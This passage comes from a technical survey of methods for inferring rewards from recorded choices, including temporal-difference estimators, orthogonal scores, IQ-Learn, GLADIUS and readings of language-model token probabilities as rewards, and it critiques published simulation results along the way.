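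The other version, approximate value iteration, replaces the formula with a series of prediction problems. The analyst puts the current estimate of x into the target, predicts the target from s and a, and uses the prediction as the new estimate. Any prediction method works, including neural networks and random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. Adusumilli and Eckardt suggest 20 rounds. At β = 0.95 the general guarantee is weak, because 19 updates reduce the starting error only to 38 per cent of its original size in the worst case. But their starting estimate, the average discounted total, gets the overall level roughly right, and differences between states shrink faster when the states change quickly.

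Both versions also make dynamic games easier to estimate. The ordinary two-step estimator has to average over every combination of rivals' actions, but these versions avoid that step because the recorded transitions already reflect what the rivals did.

Adusumilli and Eckardt tested the methods on 1,000 simulated data sets for the firm-entry problem, with 3,000 firms, seven reward parameters and β = 0.95. The table gives the mean squared error summed over the seven parameters. The corrected versions use an adjustment explained below.

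| Method | Total squared error | Seconds per data set |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.090 | 0.33 |
| Linear, corrected | 0.105 | 3.70 |
| Random forest | 0.067 | 44.69 |
| Random forest, corrected | 0.097 | 76.55 |
| Euler-equation method | 0.068 | 0.99 |
| Two-step estimator on a coarse grid | 1.109 | 0.94 |

The Euler-equation method, by Aguirregabiria and Magesan, matches the random forest and is much faster. In this form, however, it works only when the past action is the only part of the state the firm controls. The coarse grid does badly because it splits the variables at their medians, and Adusumilli and Eckardt had to merge two of the variables to avoid empty cells.

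In that last comparison, temporal differences might have looked less favorable against a stronger alternative. The simulated variables followed separate autoregressions, so an analyst who assumed this could have estimated p with a few parameters and avoided the coarse grid. Adusumilli and Eckardt did not report a comparison with that approach. They acknowledge that Rust's algorithm and NPL are more precise than their method when p is known, but argue that this advantage disappears as the model of p becomes more complicated.

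A second simulation, of a five-firm entry game, shows how much the choice of φ can affect the estimates. The true value of the competition parameter was 1. With 1,000 markets, the average estimate was 0.90 when φ contained terms up to the second order, 0.69 with third-order terms and 0.51 with fourth-order terms. With 3,000 markets, the averages were 0.96, 0.89 and 0.82. Adusumilli and Eckardt call the method fairly robust to this choice. That is true of the entry cost but hard to accept for the competition parameter with 1,000 markets. As a safeguard, they suggest choosing the φ with the smallest squared temporal-difference error on data not used for fitting. In their checks, this rule consistently selected the second-order terms.

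### Why errors in the transitions reach the reward

Because of the zero-Jacobian property, small errors in the choice probabilities have no first-order effect on the computed values, but errors in the transition probabilities p can, since the transitions aren't chosen to maximize value.

In the two-state machine example, a new machine always becomes old if the owner keeps it. Suppose the analyst knows the replacement rates exactly but believes that such a machine has a 5 per cent chance of staying new. The inferred replacement cost is then 3.38 instead of 3.445. If the analyst believes the chance is 10 per cent, the inferred cost is 3.32, so doubling the error in the transition probability roughly doubles the error in the inferred cost.

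With finitely many states, estimating p from counted frequencies only adds some variance, because the errors shrink like 1/√n, where n is the number of observations. With continuous states and no assumed form for p, the analyst has to learn whole functions, and the errors shrink more slowly. If they shrink like n^(−0.3), for example, halving them takes about ten times as much data instead of four times as much. The error in θ then shrinks just as slowly, and ordinary confidence intervals are no longer valid. Temporal-difference estimates of x and e have the same problem, because they learn the transitions indirectly.

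### An orthogonal score

The remedy is to change the equation that determines θ so that small errors in the values no longer affect it. The logit chooses θ so that the average of

m(s,a) = x(s,a) − Σ_b π_θ(b|s) x(s,b)

is zero, where π_θ is the softmax policy for Q(s,a) = θx(s,a) + e(s,a). Adusumilli and Eckardt add a correction and set the average of

m(s,a) + λ(s,a)[r(s,a) − β log π̂(a′|s′) + βQ(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)]

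to zero. The bracket is the temporal-difference error of Q. If Q is correct, this error averages zero after every state and action, so the correction doesn't change the answer. If Q is slightly wrong, the weights λ have to make the correction cancel the damage.

To find these weights, suppose the estimate of Q(s,a) is too high by a small amount v(s,a). This changes the average in three places:

- In the logit, it changes the predicted probabilities, which contributes −m(s,a)v(s,a).
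- In this period's correction, Q(s,a) appears with a minus sign, which contributes −λ(s,a)v(s,a).
- In the previous period's correction, the same Q was the next-step value, which contributes βλ(s⁻,a⁻)v(s,a), where s⁻ and a⁻ are the previous state and action.

The three contributions cancel on average for every possible v if

λ(s,a) = −m(s,a) + β E[λ(s⁻,a⁻)|s,a].

This equation has the same form as the one for x, except that it runs backwards in time. The analyst can therefore also estimate λ by temporal differences, using each recorded transition in reverse. Economists call the corrected expression an orthogonal score.

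The correction also uses estimated choice probabilities, but small errors in these again have no first-order effect.

The remaining terms are products of errors, such as the error in Q times the error in λ. Adusumilli and Eckardt require the errors in x, e, λ and π̂ all to shrink faster than n^(−1/4), so that their products shrink faster than 1/√n. With 10,000 observations, n^(−1/4) is 0.1 and 1/√n is 0.01, so fairly rough estimates of the functions can still give a precise estimate of θ. The analyst splits the data in half, estimates the functions on each half, uses them in the score on the other half, and averages the two estimates of θ. This keeps noise fitted in the first stage from reappearing in the score.

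In Adusumilli and Eckardt's firm-entry simulation, the correction made the results slightly worse. They explain that the uncorrected estimates had little bias to remove, while splitting the data added variance.

### Efficient estimates without a reward formula

Better evidence comes from van der Laan and colleagues, whose reference policy, described earlier, generalises the anchor action. They keep the softmax rule but assume no form for the reward or the transitions. They replace θ as the target of estimation with quantities that depend on the reward, such as the expected long-run reward of a given policy μ.

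Treating log π as the reward gives the right difference in value between any two policies, so a natural estimate of the value of μ uses log π̂ in the same way. Let q̂(s,a) be the estimated total of log π̂ from taking a in s and then following μ, let V̂(s) be its average over the actions of μ, and let s₀ be the state in which a person's record starts. The simple estimate is the average of V̂(s₀). The corrected estimate adds the averages of two more terms over the recorded transitions:

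w(s,a)[log π̂(a|s) + βV̂(s′) − q̂(s,a)] and w(s,a) − Σ_b π̂(b|s)w(s,b).

The weight w(s,a) is the discounted number of times that μ would take a in s, divided by how common that pair is in the record. The first term is a temporal-difference error, which corrects mistakes in q̂, and the second term corrects mistakes in log π̂. If π̂ is too high for some action, the action occurs in the record less often than π̂ predicts, and the second term lowers the estimate. The analyst can estimate q̂ by repeated regression and w by matching averages, so neither requires p.

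Van der Laan and colleagues derive the efficiency bound for such quantities, which is the smallest large-sample variance that any well-behaved estimator can achieve without further assumptions. Their estimator reaches this bound if log π̂ converges faster than n^(−1/4) and certain products of errors shrink faster than 1/√n, so a good enough q̂ can make up for a poor estimate of w, and vice versa. Adusumilli and Eckardt only conjecture that their estimator of θ reaches the corresponding bound. Van der Laan and colleagues can also estimate coefficients like θ by normalising the reward and finding the linear formula that best approximates it, which gives the coefficients a clear meaning even if the true reward isn't linear.

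They tested the correction on simulated people with four actions and two continuous state variables. One target was the value of a fixed policy, and the other was the value of the policy a softmax agent would choose if it replanned under altered conditions. Each row of the table summarises 300 data sets, and the last column shows how often a nominal 95 per cent confidence interval contained the true value.

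| Target | People | Bias, simple | Bias, corrected | Root mean squared error, simple | Root mean squared error, corrected | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed policy | 2,500 | 0.046 | 0.036 | 0.120 | 0.118 | 93.7% |
| Fixed policy | 10,000 | 0.082 | 0.014 | 0.095 | 0.051 | 97.0% |
| New plan | 2,500 | 0.115 | −0.028 | 0.130 | 0.072 | 90.0% |
| New plan | 10,000 | 0.064 | −0.009 | 0.070 | 0.030 | 94.3% |

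For the fixed policy, the bias of the simple estimate increased as the sample grew, so collecting more data would have made an analyst more confident in a wrong figure. The correction barely changed the error with 2,500 people but almost halved it with 10,000.

Van der Laan and colleagues also reconstructed records of 2,104 couples from the fertility survey that Hotz and Miller had used, and estimated how births would change if sterilisation were unavailable. At β = 0.95, the estimated change in discounted births per couple was −0.004 (confidence interval −0.019 to 0.011). The estimate is close to zero because most couples who would have chosen sterilisation would switch to temporary contraception.

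The estimated value of the couples' choices rose by 0.385 units after they lost an option, but this can't be read as a gain in welfare because the estimate leaves out taste shocks. Couples who choose sterilisation do so partly because of a favourable shock, and the calculation counts the low ordinary reward of that choice without the shock that made it worthwhile.

### Temporal differences in simulated futures

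An analyst who has estimates of p can still use temporal differences to save computation. *Reinforcement Learning Based Computationally Efficient Conditional Choice Simulation Estimation* (Khwaja and Srivastava, 2026) applies them to the method of Hotz, Miller and colleagues, which simulates future paths and uses each one to value only the state–action pair where it began. Khwaja and Srivastava instead update the value of every pair along the path except the last. After each simulated step, they use the current estimate for the next pair in place of the rest of the path, so the path can be much shorter.

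In tests on a machine-replacement model and a model of food purchases, the new method's estimates were up to three or four orders of magnitude more accurate than those from ordinary forward simulation, with paths up to ten times shorter. The new method was 6 to 14 times as fast with about 5.77 million states, and about 70 times as fast with β close to 1.

These gains come from reducing simulation error. The method still takes p̂ and π̂ from a first stage, and more simulation cannot remove their sampling error. With a modest data set, that error could easily outweigh the improvement. Ordinary forward simulation is also a slow benchmark when β is near 1, because its paths must be very long.

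### When temporal differences go wrong

Khwaja and Srivastava keep a separate value for each state and action, and they criticise methods that approximate the values with chosen functions. Even with unlimited data, the linear method doesn't generally find the best approximation that its functions allow. Its error can be up to 1/(1 − β) times that of the best approximation, which is 20 times at β = 0.95 and 10,000 times at Rust's β = 0.9999. Adusumilli and Eckardt prove a worst-case bound with the same factor, but part of the error may be a constant shift in all the values, which doesn't affect choices. In theory, adding functions to φ as the sample grows eliminates the error, though the entry game shows that too many can do harm in a small sample.

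A more serious failure can occur when the data come from a policy other than the one being valued. Adusumilli and Eckardt avoid this by valuing the recorded policy itself. Let v(s,a) = φ(s,a)ᵀω for any weights ω. If the record is stationary, next period's states and actions have the same distribution as this period's, so the average of v(s,a)v(s′,a′) can't exceed the average of v(s,a)². The average of v(s,a)[v(s,a) − βv(s′,a′)] is therefore at least (1 − β) times the average of v(s,a)², which is positive. So the equations for ω always have a unique solution, and the average update moves ω towards it.

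The argument fails if a′ comes from a different policy. Suppose an analyst wants the value of never replacing the two-state machine when keeping an old machine costs 1 unit per period. The correct values are −9 for a new machine and −10 for an old one. The analyst uses a crude approximation with a single weight, ω, that values a new machine at ω and an old one at 2ω. In data from an owner who never replaces, almost every machine is old, and the updates settle at ω = −5. This gives the correct −10 for an old machine but −5 instead of −9 for a new one.

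Now suppose the data come from the usual owner, who replaces 10 per cent of new machines and 40 per cent of old ones, and the analyst uses only the periods in which he kept the machine. In 40 per cent of these the machine was new. The average update is then proportional to

0.4 × (0.9 × 2ω − ω) + 0.6 × 2 × (−1 + 0.9 × 2ω − 2ω) = 0.08ω − 1.2.

If ω starts at zero, it becomes negative, each update is then more negative than the last, and the estimate diverges to minus infinity. Solving for the ω at which the average update is zero avoids this divergence but gives ω = 15. The analyst would then conclude that a policy that brings only costs is worth +15 or +30.

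Kang calls this failure the "deadly triad" because it requires approximate values, targets built from the current estimates, and data from another policy all at once. The risk arises whenever an analyst values a policy that nobody followed, including an anchor action or the policy people would adopt under new rules. It also arises in the second pass of NPL, which values the fitted policy instead of the recorded one, although the two may be close enough for this not to matter.

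Finally, people choose according to what they expect to happen, while the recorded transitions show what did happen. Temporal-difference methods, like the estimators that use p̂, assume that expectations match outcomes on average. If couples in the fertility survey overestimated their chance of pregnancy, the estimation would still use the true chance from the recorded births, and the estimated reward for having children would have to be too low to fit the couples' caution.

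## How does inverse soft Q-learning differ from the two-step method?

Temporal-difference estimators avoid estimating the transition probabilities, but they still estimate the choice probabilities first and then fit a reward. Inverse soft Q-learning merges these steps by searching directly over the choice-specific values Q, since each Q implies both a policy and a reward. The name comes from soft Q-learning, a method for the forward problem of finding a good policy when the reward is known.

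### The forward problem

In ordinary Q-learning, which dates from 1989, the learner takes an action, observes the reward and the next state, and moves Q(s,a) a little towards r(s,a) + β max Q(s′,a′). Rawat and Rust explain that this converges only if the learner keeps trying every action in every state. A learner that always picks the action with the largest Q soon stops trying the others.

Tuomas Haarnoja and colleagues resolved this conflict in 2017 with soft Q-learning, which adds the entropy bonus to the reward. The update becomes

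Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α[r(s,a) + β log Σ_a′ exp Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)],

where α is a small step size. The learner chooses by the softmax rule, so every action keeps a positive probability. The updates settle at the solution of the soft Bellman equation, which is the same Q that Rust's algorithm computes in its inner loop. Soft Q-learning gets there by experience, without transition probabilities.

### Choosing the values first

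An analyst could infer a reward by running soft Q-learning for every candidate, but that would be full inverse planning again. Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, avoid the repetition by solving the soft Bellman equation for the reward instead of for Q:

r_Q(s,a) = Q(s,a) − β Σ_s′ p(s′|s,a) V_Q(s′), where V_Q(s) = log Σ_a exp Q(s,a).

They call this step the inverse soft Bellman operator. It computes a reward from Q with one subtraction for each state and action, whereas computing Q from a reward requires solving for all the states together. In the two-state machine example, keeping an old machine has a Q of −13.32 and leads to another old machine, worth −12.81. The reward for keeping it is therefore −13.32 + 0.9 × 12.81 = −1.79, the true cost of wear. Every Q solves the soft Bellman equation for some reward, so a search over all possible Qs covers all possible rewards.

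IQ-Learn chooses the Q that maximises

J(Q) = E[r_Q(s,a)] − (1 − β) E[V_Q(s₀)] − E[ψ(r_Q(s,a))].

The first and third averages run over the recorded choices, with later periods discounted, and the second runs over the starting states s₀.

- The first term is what the recorded person earns per period under the candidate reward.
- The second is the most that anyone could earn per period under the same reward, counting the entropy bonus.
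- The third is a penalty on large rewards, usually a constant times the squared reward. It is also called a regulariser.

Earlier methods optimized a similar objective by training two neural networks against each other, one for the reward and one for a policy that does well under it. This training is often unstable. Garg and colleagues need only one function, Q, when there are finitely many actions, because the best policy for any Q is its softmax. They also prove that J is concave in Q, so a search over a table of Q values can't get stuck at a local maximum. With continuous actions, the sum inside V_Q becomes an integral that is too hard to compute, so they train a second network to approximate the policy.

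Kang shows that the first two terms have a simpler meaning. Along any path, V(s₀) equals the discounted sum of V(s) − βV(s′), because each period's second part cancels the next period's first part. The second term of J is therefore the average of V_Q(s) − βV_Q(s′) over the record. Subtracting it from the first term leaves

E[Q(s,a) − V_Q(s)] = E[log π_Q(a|s)],

where π_Q is the softmax of Q. This is the average log-likelihood of the recorded choices.

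### Beside the Hotz–Miller inversion

Apart from its penalty, IQ-Learn fits a flexible logit to the choices, as many analysts do in the first stage of a two-step estimator. With plenty of data and a weak penalty, the fitted policy matches the recorded one, and the differences in Q between actions in each state equal the differences in log π that Hotz and Miller's inversion gives. Both methods go from a policy to values and then to a reward without a planning loop. The table compares them step by step.

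| | Two-step estimator | IQ-Learn |
|---|---|---|
| Choice probabilities | Estimated first, then fixed | Softmax of the current Q, revised at every update |
| Future values | Value of following the first-stage policy | V_Q, computed from the current Q |
| Transitions | Estimated probabilities p̂ | Recorded or newly sampled next states |
| Reward | A formula with parameters θ | Any function, computed from Q |
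| What sets the level of Q in each state | The reward formula | The penalty |

The last row matters most for inferring preferences. Adding the same amount to Q for every action in a state changes the reward but not the softmax policy or the likelihood. A two-step analyst can rule out most such shifts by assuming, for example, that replacing a machine costs the same in every state. IQ-Learn doesn't restrict the reward, so only the penalty ψ distinguishes between rewards that differ only by such shifts, and it pushes the estimate toward small rewards whether or not they are the true ones.

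For the two-state machine, we can work out which reward a squared penalty selects when the record is long and the penalty is too weak to affect the fit. The last column of the table gives the predicted replacement rate for old machines after the lubricant change described earlier, which gave a new machine a 50 per cent chance of staying new if the owner keeps it.

| Reward | Keep new | Keep old | Replace new | Replace old | Predicted rate, old |
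|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | −1.79 | −3.45 | −3.45 | 54% |
| Reward the penalty selects | 0.05 | 0.07 | −1.77 | 0.04 | 36% |

Both rewards imply the original replacement rates of 10 and 40 per cent, but under the selected reward, wear costs nothing and replacing an old machine is free. The owner keeps the machine in 69 per cent of periods, so the penalty falls most heavily on the rewards for keeping and pushes them towards zero. An analyst who had used keeping as the anchor action, with a reward of zero, would have inferred almost the same reward and made the same wrong prediction, but would at least have had to state the assumption.

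Garg and colleagues acknowledge that their rewards depend on the dynamics of the environment and so don't transfer easily to a new one.

### What IQ-Learn achieved

Garg and colleagues mainly tested imitation, which doesn't require the right member of the family. In one set of tests, the learner could also practise in the environment. After one demonstration of a simulated humanoid walking, IQ-Learn scored 5,227, compared with 5,313 for the expert and 645 for the best of three earlier methods. On Atari games with 20 demonstrations, it scored three to seven times as high as an earlier method, relative to random play. On a simulated hopping robot, the learned rewards had a correlation of 0.99 with the true ones. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one task, in the environment where the learning took place.

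Without practice, IQ-Learn clearly beat behavioural cloning, which just fits a policy to the recorded choices, on three small control tasks. Later tests on the same tasks did not reproduce this advantage. In *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL*, Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain (2025) compared the two methods with 1 to 15 demonstrations, and behavioural cloning did at least as well in all fifteen comparisons. The differences were mostly small, except on a simulated lunar lander with a single demonstration, where behavioural cloning reached 103 per cent of the expert's average score and IQ-Learn 84 per cent. These results are unsurprising because, by Kang's algebra, IQ-Learn's objective is that of behavioural cloning plus a penalty when the learner has only the record. The tests don't bear on the humanoid and Atari results, where practice could teach the learner about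 states that the expert never visited.

### An anchor in place of the penalty

Kang and colleagues wanted the reward itself, so they replaced the penalty with an anchor action a₀ whose reward the analyst knows. Their method, GLADIUS, chooses Q to minimise the average of

−log π_Q(a|s) + 1{a = a₀} [r(s,a₀) + β E[V_Q(s′)|s,a₀] − Q(s,a₀)]²,

where 1{a = a₀} is one if the recorded action is the anchor and zero otherwise. The first part is the likelihood, which determines the differences in Q within each state. The bracket is the Bellman error, the amount by which Q fails to satisfy the soft Bellman equation. It contains no unknown reward, because the analyst computes it only for the anchor, and setting it to zero determines the level of Q in each state. Together the two parts determine Q, and the reward follows by subtraction as in IQ-Learn.

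The expectation in the bracket brings back the bias of squared temporal-difference errors, which favours values that vary too little. If the analyst replaces the expectation with the value of the recorded next state, the bracket becomes a one-step error, and for any Q,

average squared one-step error = (Bellman error)² + β² Var(V_Q(s′)),

where the variance is over the next states that could follow s and a. The extra term doesn't shrink as the record grows. Two independent next states from the same starting point would solve the problem, but a record of behaviour normally contains one.

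To see the size of the bias, suppose the owner already uses the new lubricant and the analyst takes keeping as the anchor, with its true rewards of 0 and −1.79. A new machine is worth 2.00 units more than an old one. If the owner keeps a new machine, next period's value is therefore 1.00 above or below its average, and the one-step error is +0.9 or −0.9. For new machines that are kept, the correct Q has a Bellman error of zero but an average squared one-step error of 0.81.

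Now suppose the analyst fits the choice probabilities exactly and sets the remaining levels by minimising the squared one-step errors. The difference in value between new and old machines shrinks from 2.00 to 0.62. The average squared error across the machines the owner keeps falls from 0.56 to 0.18, which looks like a better fit. But the inferred replacement cost is 1.68 for an old machine and 3.05 for a new one, when the true cost is 3.445 for both. The same bias enters IQ-Learn's squared penalty if the analyst computes r_Q from a single recorded next state.

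### Two networks

GLADIUS removes the bias with a second function, ζ(s,a), which predicts V_Q(s′) from the current state and action. The best prediction is the average of V_Q(s′) for that state and action, and its mean squared error is the variance to be subtracted. Separate networks represent Q and ζ, and training alternates between them.

1. Draw a batch of transitions and adjust ζ to bring ζ(s,a) closer to V_Q(s′).
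2. Draw another batch and adjust Q to lower the negative log-likelihood plus, for anchor actions, the squared one-step error minus β²(V_Q(s′) − ζ(s,a))².
3. After the last round, compute the reward r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − βζ(s,a).

For the new machines that the owner keeps, the second step subtracts 0.81 from 0.81, which gives the correct value of zero. The third step reuses ζ in place of the transition probabilities, so the analyst never estimates p. If each action has only one possible outcome, as when a language model adds a chosen word to a text, the variance is zero and the first step is unnecessary.

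An analyst can also predict the effect of a subsidy without p by adding the subsidy to the inferred rewards and running an ordinary reinforcement-learning method on the recorded transitions. Predicting the effect of the lubricant still requires a transition model, because the lubricant changes the transitions.

### The convergence guarantee

Minimising a neural network's loss can end at a poor local minimum. Kang and colleagues prove that this can't happen to GLADIUS under certain conditions. They show that the loss f then satisfies the Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality,

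½‖∇f‖² ≥ c(f − f*),

where f* is the lowest possible loss and c is a positive constant. The slope can be zero only where f equals f*, so every flat point is a global minimum even though the loss need not be convex. The error in Q then has a part that shrinks like 1/√N with the number of observations and a part that shrinks, in the favourable case, like T^(−1/4) with the number of updates. Halving the second part takes sixteen times as many updates.

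One condition is that the network can represent the true Q. Another is that small changes in its weights can move its outputs at all the recorded points in any combination. This second condition requires at least as many weights as points, which is demanding when nearly every recorded state is different. Kang and colleagues show that sufficiently wide networks satisfy it under standard assumptions about their training. However, a network that flexible could also overfit severely by giving each recorded action a probability close to one.

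### Tests on simulated buses

Kang and colleagues simulated a small version of Rust's workshop with 20 mileage levels and β = 0.95. Keeping an engine has a cost equal to its mileage, replacing it costs 5, and each bus has a record of 100 periods. The table gives the average error in the inferred reward, as a percentage of the true reward, over the choices in held-out records. Rust's algorithm had the exact transition probabilities and the correct linear formula for the reward. SAmQ, by Sinong Geng and colleagues, groups similar states to make planning easier. It ran out of memory on the largest samples.

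| Buses | Rust's algorithm | GLADIUS | SAmQ | IQ-Learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3.62 | 3.44 | 4.92 | 114 |
| 1,000 | 0.71 | 0.52 | 1.55 | 113 |
| 5,000 | 0.40 | 0.12 | – | 119 |

Surprisingly, GLADIUS does better than Rust's algorithm, which has the right formula and the true transitions. Kang and colleagues point out that most of the recorded buses have low mileage, where the network fits well. But the methods also started with different information. GLADIUS needs an anchor, and its estimates of the replacement cost lie between 4.999 and 5.002 even with 50 buses, which indicates that replacement was the anchor and that GLADIUS was given its cost. Rust's algorithm had to estimate it. In the 50-bus example that Kang and colleagues print in detail, replacements make up 44 per cent of the held-out choices, and leaving them out raises the error of GLADIUS to 6.2 per cent, against 3.5 per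 cent for Rust's algorithm. In their example with 1,000 buses, GLADIUS remains ahead without the replacements, by 0.5 to 1.2 per cent.

The linear formula also helps at mileages that the record barely covers. With 50 buses, nobody kept an engine at mileage 10 in the held-out records. The true reward for doing so is −10. Rust's algorithm estimated it at −9.65, and GLADIUS estimated it at −13.68.

These tests provide little evidence about the correction for squared errors because replacement is the anchor. A replaced engine always returns to the lowest mileage, so the next state's value has no variance to subtract.

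IQ-Learn's errors of more than 100 per cent may arise because the penalty selected a member of the family other than the true reward. Kang and colleagues instead attribute them to a Q that may not satisfy the Bellman equation. But IQ-Learn's Q always satisfies the soft Bellman equation for r_Q by definition, as Kang's lecture note says, though it need not satisfy the equation for the true reward. The penalty also pulls rewards towards zero, and reporting a reward of zero everywhere would give an error of exactly 100 per cent. The comparison confirms that IQ-Learn doesn't identify the reward, but it isn't a fair contest because only one method has an anchor.

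In a harder test, Kang and colleagues added irrelevant variables to the state without marking them as irrelevant. With 1,000 buses, GLADIUS had an error of 1.2 per cent with 2 extra variables, 2.5 per cent with 5, 6.1 per cent with 20 and 11.4 per cent with 100. SAmQ had an error of 1.8 per cent with 2 extra variables and 2.8 per cent with 5, and produced no results with more than 5. A grid over 100 extra variables would have more than 10¹³⁰ states, so no method that visits every state could be used.

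The convergence guarantee doesn't cover this test, however, because the Q network had far fewer weights than values to fit. It had two hidden layers of 10 units, or about 1,150 weights if each variable enters as one number. The training records contained 80,000 observations, nearly all in different states, so there were about 160,000 values of Q to fit. The good results are evidence that GLADIUS can work outside the conditions of the proof, at least when the extra variables are pure noise and the true reward is simple.

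Kang and colleagues did not compare GLADIUS with the 2025 method of van der Laan, Kallus and Bibaut, which needs only ordinary regressions. That comparison would show whether training two networks together is worth the extra effort.

### Keeping the planning step

Offline maximum-likelihood inverse reinforcement learning, which Siliang Zeng and colleagues proposed in 2023, by contrast keeps the planning loop. The analyst first fits a model of the transitions to the record. For each trial reward, the computer solves the soft planning problem in that model, then adjusts the reward to make the recorded choices more likely. The model may be badly wrong about actions that the record rarely shows, and planning will favor any whose value it overestimates. Zeng and colleagues therefore lower the values of poorly covered states and actions.

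Kang describes Zeng and colleagues' method as a neural-network version of Hotz and Miller's, since both estimate the transitions and then fit a reward. But Hotz and Miller take future behaviour from the choice frequencies, while Zeng and colleagues recompute it for every reward. Their method is therefore closer to Rust's, and like Rust's it works better when data are scarce but needs more computation. Kang reports a guarantee under linear assumptions, in which part of the reward error shrinks with more data and the rest comes from errors in the transition model.

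Kang and colleagues included the method in their bus tests and gave it the exact transition probabilities. Its error was within 0.3 percentage points of that of Rust's algorithm at every sample size. The tests didn't measure how much accuracy it loses when it has to learn the transitions, because they were supplied.

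## Can a reward be read off a language model's probabilities?

Writing is also a sequence of choices, since each word limits what can sensibly come next. In the decision problem, the state s is the text so far, including any prompt, and the action a is the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The next state s′ is s with a added. This transition is deterministic, so the analyst needs no transition model. The problem ends when the writer chooses an end-of-text token.

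A language model already supplies the first stage. It is a neural network trained to predict the next token in texts people have written. It gives every possible token a score, called a logit, and the softmax of these scores is its estimate of π(a|s). Counting couldn't provide this estimate, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ different ten-token texts. Full inverse planning would require training a new model by reinforcement learning for every candidate reward, whereas an existing model can compute the probabilities for a whole text in one pass.

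Because texts end, the sum of future rewards is finite without discounting, so β can be 1. The formula that recovers a reward from choice probabilities then becomes

r(s,a) = log π(a|s) + V(s) − V(s′),

with V = 0 once the text is finished.

### Adding up a text

Suppose a model answers a prompt with three tokens, the last being the closing marker, and gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.25. The table shows the rewards for two different sets of values V, with V listed for the state before each token.

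| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| log π | −0.69 | −0.22 | −1.39 | −2.30 |
| Reward if V is 4, 6, 3 | −2.69 | 2.78 | 1.61 | 1.70 |
| Reward if V is 4, 1, 5 | 2.31 | −4.22 | 3.61 | 1.70 |

The second token looks good with one set of values and bad with the other, but the total is the same because every V except the first cancels. This total is the log-probability of the whole answer plus V(prompt), here −2.30 + 4. All answers to a prompt share the same V(prompt), so the difference in reward between two answers is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities.

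Token rewards that differ only by shaping give the same probabilities, so the probabilities can't determine the reward of a single token. Treating the logits as Q picks out one set of values, but training gives no reason to trust those values. In the usual design, the last layer multiplies a vector that represents the text by a matrix with one row per token. Adding the same vector to every row would change V throughout without changing any probability.

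### Frequency and preference

The totals are better determined, but they are only frequencies on a logarithmic scale. If writers give one answer twice as often as another, the more common answer's reward is 0.69 higher, whether writers believe it, find it polite or remember it more easily.

The number of ways to say something also affects the inferred reward. Suppose 90 per cent of writers answer a question correctly, in a thousand equally common wordings, and 10 per cent repeat one wrong stock phrase. Each correct text has a probability of 0.0009, so the wrong phrase gets a reward 4.7 units higher than any of them. The model assumes independent taste shocks, so with a thousand correct wordings, one will often have a large shock even if the writer cares little for any of them. Real writers don't have a thousand separate tastes for saying the same thing. A nested logit could allow for this,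 but the analyst would have to know which texts mean the same thing.

Length causes a similar problem. Log-probabilities are never above zero, so an extra token cannot raise the total, and a careful explanation usually scores below a one-word reply. *Capturing Nuanced Preferences* (2025), which also treats logits as Q, uses the average log-likelihood per token instead of the sum. This removes the direct penalty on length, but the resulting ranking is no longer the one the softmax model implies.

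### IQ-Learn for text

Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, applied IQ-Learn to language models of up to 3 billion parameters. They rewrote its objective as a loss for each token,

−log π(a|s) + λ[log π(a|s) + V(s) − βV(s′)]².

The first part is ordinary next-token training. The bracket is the reward, so the second part is IQ-Learn's penalty on large rewards, with strength λ. When no text was generated during training, each update took 4 to 44 per cent longer than an ordinary one, depending on the model. The resulting models did slightly better on tasks such as school mathematics and summarisation, and their answers were more varied.

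Wulfmeier and colleagues also checked whether the rewards tracked the quality of generated text. With ordinary training, the rank correlation between the total reward and standard quality scores was between −0.05 and 0.04. With IQ-Learn, it was 0.41 to 0.65 for summaries, 0.43 for translations and 0.17 for mathematics. IQ-Learn also trained on the model's own text, which gave it examples of poor writing to compare with the human examples. The near-zero figures may understate how well the rewards from ordinary training track quality, because the correlations compare answers to different prompts and so include V(prompt), which ordinary training leaves undetermined. Comparing several answers to the same prompt would have been a fairer test.

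### Rewards from fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning trains a general language model further on example answers. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, prove that on the token problem without discounting, this is the same as maximising IQ-Learn's objective without its penalty. They conclude that fine-tuning learns a reward for every token as well as a policy. They also prove that the error in the reward is at most 1/μ times the error in the policy, where μ measures how strongly the penalty curves. Ordinary fine-tuning corresponds to the objective with no penalty, so this bound doesn't cover the reward it learns.

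Their method, Dense-Path REINFORCE, avoids V. They fine-tune a model on 100,000 examples and save a copy halfway through. The reward for a token is its log-probability under the finished model minus its log-probability under the halfway copy. The finished model then writes new answers to the same prompts, and training makes each token more likely if the total reward from that token onwards is high.

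Li, Vu and colleagues tried this on four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. The table shows how often GPT-4o rated each method's answers above the fine-tuned model's on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts. SPIN and GSIL are earlier methods that use the same examples together with the model's own answers.

| Method | LLaMA-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
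| SPIN | 53.3% | 51.4% | 55.0% | 54.7% |
| GSIL | 56.7% | 53.3% | 54.8% | 57.1% |
| Same reward, given only at the end of the text | 60.3% | 54.6% | 49.8% | 58.0% |
| Dense-Path REINFORCE | 62.5% | 55.2% | 60.7% | 58.9% |
| log π with the V terms | 59.3% | 52.9% | 51.8% | 56.0% |
| log π alone | 46.4% | 44.9% | 40.3% | 48.1% |

Using log π alone as the reward made the models worse than before in 11 of 12 comparisons across three sets of prompts. Li, Vu and colleagues attribute this to the length problem, since a model can raise this reward by stopping early. Subtracting the halfway copy's log-probability largely cancels the length problem. But the length problem doesn't explain why the version with the V terms did so much better. The shaping argument implies that this version should have pushed the models in the same direction as log π alone, so the difference probably comes from noise or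 training details.

The successful reward measures what the model learned in the second half of fine-tuning, and training on it moves the model further in that direction. In one example, a worker earned overtime at 1.2 times her normal rate, and the experimenters changed a correct solution to use 2.2 instead. The wrong digit got a low reward, while most other tokens' rewards hardly changed. A reward like this can be useful for training, but it is harder to interpret it as what the people behind the examples wanted, partly because language models wrote many of the examples.

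### A general reward from logits

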